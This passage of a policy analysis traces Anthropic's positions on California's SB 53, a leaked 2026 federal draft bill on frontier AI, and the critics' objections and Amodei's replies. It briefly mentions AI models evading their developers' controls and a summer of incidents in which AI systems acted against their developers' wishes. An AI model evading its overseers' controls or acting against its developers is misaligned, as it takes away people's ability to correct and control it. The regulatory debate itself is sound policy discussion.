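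Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but expected AI to keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. It argued that without a legal duty, developers might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete as their models grew more powerful. It also contrasted SB 53's reliance on disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

SB 53 is much closer to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024 than to the original SB 1047. Developers decide what goes into their frameworks, and they have 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had wanted. The law has no general duty to take reasonable care against critical harm, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no compulsory outside audit and no requirement to be able to shut a model down. It goes further than Anthropic's 2024 position might have suggested by letting whistleblowers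 report specific and substantial dangers to the public as well as breaches of the rules, and by giving the state, through the summaries on internal models, some view of dangers that arise before release.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 therefore disproves one LessWrong commenter's claim that the company pushed back against every proposal to regulate AI. It does not resolve the objections of people who wanted the state to be able to stop a careless developer before a disaster, because a company can comply with SB 53 by writing a weak framework and keeping to it. Anthropic admitted some of the gaps when it endorsed the bill. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, and warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models.

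By 2026 Anthropic was asking for stricter rules. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. Anthropic proposed requiring developers of those systems to test for serious risks and bring in independent evaluators. Amodei had written in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, and the change came roughly on that schedule, though critics could reasonably reply that they had wanted these requirements in 2024.

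### Comparison with other companies

In September 2025, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety practices posted a survey on LessWrong of the companies' policy advocacy. The table lists the main positions from that survey, along with OpenAI's later reaction to SB 53.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal preemption | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then neutral on the final version | Endorsed | Opposed | Signed |
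| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed, then "pleased" with the law | Supported | Signed |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | No position listed | Supported, with a light federal framework | Signed |
| Meta | Registered "concerns" | "Step in [the right] direction", after it passed | Supported | Refused |

The survey counted Anthropic as neutral on the final SB 1047 because its author thought many people had read the August letter as more supportive than it was. It also found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, had lobbied against the relevant part of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI executives were involved in a political fund with a reported $100 million or more to spend on opposing AI regulation, and Meta had set up two funds of its own. The survey's author judged Anthropic's recommendations better for safety than its rivals', but complained that they included no "real regulation"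 and that the company basically opposed anything beyond transparency. The comparison is credible because the author had no wish to flatter Anthropic. It also shows how low the standard was, since the author thought SB 53 was probably too weak to matter much, though experts the author trusted were more hopeful.

### The accusation from the White House

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked Anthropic for wanting too much regulation. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry or one of its firms bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was responding to Clark, who had recently published a speech comparing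 humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark room.

Clark called the criticism "perplexing", according to The Decoder, and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues. In a reply on X, he added that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and the importance of a federal standard. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reported that Anthropic had spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter's total, but found little evidence that it was solely responsible for the state laws. In *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, offered another reason for the hostility, saying that when one major company accepts regulation, it "makes everyone in the industry look selfish".

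Sacks's theory that Anthropic was trying to burden small rivals fits the company's record poorly. In 2024, Anthropic asked lawmakers to raise the threshold for fine-tuned models, and it praised SB 53 for exempting start-ups. Clark also complained that the RAISE Act would hurt smaller companies, which is nearly the same complaint Sacks made about Anthropic.

Sacks did touch on a real difficulty, which Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* describes as a conflict between the company's roles. Anthropic is a leading source of information about what advanced AI can do, and it also campaigns for particular laws. Politicians who dislike those laws have a reason to distrust the information, even when it is accurate.

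## The leaked federal draft bill of 2026 and Anthropic's defence

A year after endorsing SB 53, Anthropic wrote its own federal AI safety bill and showed the confidential draft to members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the draft represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals it had been promoting since June. The spokesperson called these "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices.

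### How the draft would work

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe a process with these steps:

1. Outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department. They can certify themselves, because the draft sets no standards for them and requires no licence.
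2. An evaluator periodically examines a lab and its frontier models. The lab may pay for this as long as the payment does not depend on the results.
3. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
4. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it must petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.
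5. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It must also consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. SB 1047 had set its damage threshold at $500 million.

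The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's 2026 law SB 315. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and their courts could still hold companies liable under common law. Stanciuc reported that no federal agency except Commerce could suspend a model, though Cimino said the draft did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls.

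Anthropic had a recent reason to want a court involved. According to the Cato Institute, the Trump administration put export controls on the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 without publicly explaining why, and Anthropic blocked access to them for all users. In talks on another bill, Anthropic had also objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, and wanted the bill to make companies disclose risks publicly. Three senators were close to proposing that bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

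### The objections and Cimino's answers

Hashim, who writes for the AI publication Transformer, thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That bill grew out of a discussion draft the two had released in June, which LawAI called "the best attempt to design a federal framework". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the June text would have made large labs hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Labs that broke the rules could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But Hashim thought Anthropic's draft had better rules than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

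**Evaluators.** Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants need a licence and can lose it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, added that the government's only source of information inside the lab would probably be an evaluator the lab had picked. Cimino replied that a revised text would make it clearer that states could help set standards for evaluators. That would help in states that chose to set them, but it would not by itself create a federal standard.

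Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode and a former employee of one of SB 1047's co-sponsors, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directs the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. A judge would still hear about the second harm, since Commerce's petition would focus on it, but in a close case the instruction would favour the developer. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

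Cimino answered that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison because those dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He acknowledged that a judge could issue a temporary order without first notifying the company, but called this "a fig leaf". He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

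The case for Mowshowitz's order of events is stronger when the danger is grave, because a company can recover from wrongly losing a few weeks of sales but the victims of a catastrophe may not recover. Cimino's worry about abuse is also realistic after the events of June. Mowshowitz agreed that the government had handled the Fable 5 shutdown terribly, and saw this as a reason to create a formal procedure with a quick right of challenge.

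Critics thought the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion were too high. Cimino said Anthropic had taken them directly from California law and that they did not absolve companies of liability, but he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz regarded them as an old compromise that had become harder to defend now that there were real incidents to argue from, including one involving the AI company Hugging Face. For the largest dangers, the thresholds may matter less than the word "imminent". A model that could kill millions easily meets the 50-person threshold, but Commerce would still have to show that the harm was close.

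Hashim accepted that the draft treated state laws much as FRONTIER did, except that it also barred states from ordering a model's suspension. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June version of FRONTIER limited its override to three years. Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard", and that any override should be narrow. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill unless it constrained regulation. He conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, partly to preserve state rules on whether a lab is able to shut a model down.

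The principle is consistent with Amodei's position in 2025, when he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. Mowshowitz objected that the draft did not meet Cimino's condition because its federal standard was not very strong.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim found this indefensible in a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thought AI might become fully able to improve itself within a year. It also conflicts with Anthropic's earlier position that SB 53 should let regulators update the rules. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the draft's other problems. But Congress might not return to the subject for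 years, and the override of state laws would be in force in the meantime.

### What returned from 2024

The 2026 draft set a high bar for government action before any harm occurred, as did Anthropic's July 2024 letter. It also left no agency able to write detailed safety rules. Anthropic's request to abolish the Frontier Model Division would have had much the same effect.

Critics again complained that Anthropic's proposals were too weak given its stated fears. In June 2026 Amodei had written that the early steps governments were taking were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. By the autumn his company was circulating a draft bill that was weaker in important ways than one already before Congress. Hashim applied the seat-at-the-table argument to the draft, writing that it made Anthropic's "safety-first pitch ring hollow".

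Anthropic's defenders argued during the SB 1047 dispute that a weaker bill that passes is better than a strong one that fails, and they could argue the same here. The June version of FRONTIER met "withering criticism" from leading members of both parties, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. But Hashim thought Congress had since become more open to strong rules, after a summer of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' wishes. He thought a weak law might use up that opportunity.

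The dispute over Anthropic's 2024 letters had not involved preemption or evaluators paid by the labs. In 2024 Anthropic was asking for changes to a senator's bill, and its defenders could attribute some of its requests to the need for compromise. The company chose the starting text of the 2026 draft itself, so that draft is better evidence of what it was willing to accept.

Habryka does not appear to have commented publicly on the draft or on Amodei's later defence of it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an essay by Amodei, Mowshowitz wrote that he "broadly" agreed with Habryka about the essay's ending, which Mowshowitz read as Amodei affirming his commitment to racing. This is Mowshowitz's summary rather than Habryka's own words, and it does not concern Anthropic's lobbying.

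### Amodei's account of 2025 and 2026

Amodei defended the company's record against an article accusing Anthropic of inconsistency, in the December 2026 post that also gave his account of SB 1047. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), published by the Chinese news site ifeng, translates the whole post. Amodei wrote that the leaked text was only an attempt to put the Advanced AI Framework into legislative language at the request of some congressional offices. He took responsibility for two mistakes, saying that the company should not have packaged the language to look like a complete bill and that the text was too broad on preemption. He wrote that he had not read it himself because it was not a serious attempt to get a bill passed. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it, as he had worked through SB 1047.

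This makes the draft look more like carelessness than a deliberate retreat. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on the proposals. Amodei also maintained that there was no difference between what Anthropic published and what it advocated elsewhere. Cimino had already said that the preemption language needed changing to better match the framework, so the lobbying text did differ from the published one on preemption.

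Amodei softened his tone on the court procedure but conceded nothing of substance. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nothing forces it to follow a rigorous process, while an agency that must justify itself to a court tends to be stricter. He named no agency as an example. Even if he is right, that is a reason to make Commerce give reasons for its decisions, not a reason for a court to give no weight to the department's expertise or for the draft to mention only the harms of blocking.

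Amodei described most of the company's work in these two years as defence against a coalition opposed to regulation. He wrote that Anthropic had fought several attempts at federal preemption and had funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), the company gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a group backing candidates who support AI safety rules, while Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year. An unimpressed LessWrong commenter read the company's stated aim of "flexible regulation" as a wish not to be bound in advance to costly decisions.

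According to Amodei, Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft of SB 53, but the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He wrote that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He did not identify those bills or say whether any had become law, which makes the claim difficult to check.

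Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in passing the strongest AI law in the country, in Illinois. That law, SB 315, goes further than the California and New York laws it builds on. AP reported that it requires an independent auditor to review whether developers are complying with their own policies, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called outside audits the law's main distinguishing feature. Amodei gave no details of Anthropic's role. The bill passed almost unanimously, so it may not have needed much help winning votes, though a company can also influence how a bill is written. Anthropic's own federal draft would have overridden the law a few months after Illinois adopted it.

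The company's record on a second Illinois bill is clearer. SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability when their models caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's opposition fits its position in 2024, when it proposed liability after a catastrophe as the main substitute for enforcement beforehand. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have had good reason to support the bill.

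For the future, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support five measures from an essay he had published the week before:

- internal risk assessments by AI companies;
- compulsory testing and audits;
- evaluators who work inside a company with access like that of its employees;
- waiting periods to slow the cycle in which AI systems help to build their successors;
- limits on the pace of development that can delay or block a model on safety grounds.

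He added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. This differs from Anthropic's position when it endorsed SB 53, which was that federal rules were better than "a patchwork of state regulations". A federal minimum would let the patchwork continue. Giving evaluators the same access as employees would also address much of the criticism of the leaked draft, if the evaluators had to meet a common standard.

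Amodei said it would soon be clear that Anthropic supports the measures it has said it will support, but added that the company and safety advocates might disagree about how to implement each measure and about its political prospects. Anthropic cited both implementation and political prospects to explain its position on SB 1047, so the same dispute could arise over the next bill even if Anthropic keeps its promise.
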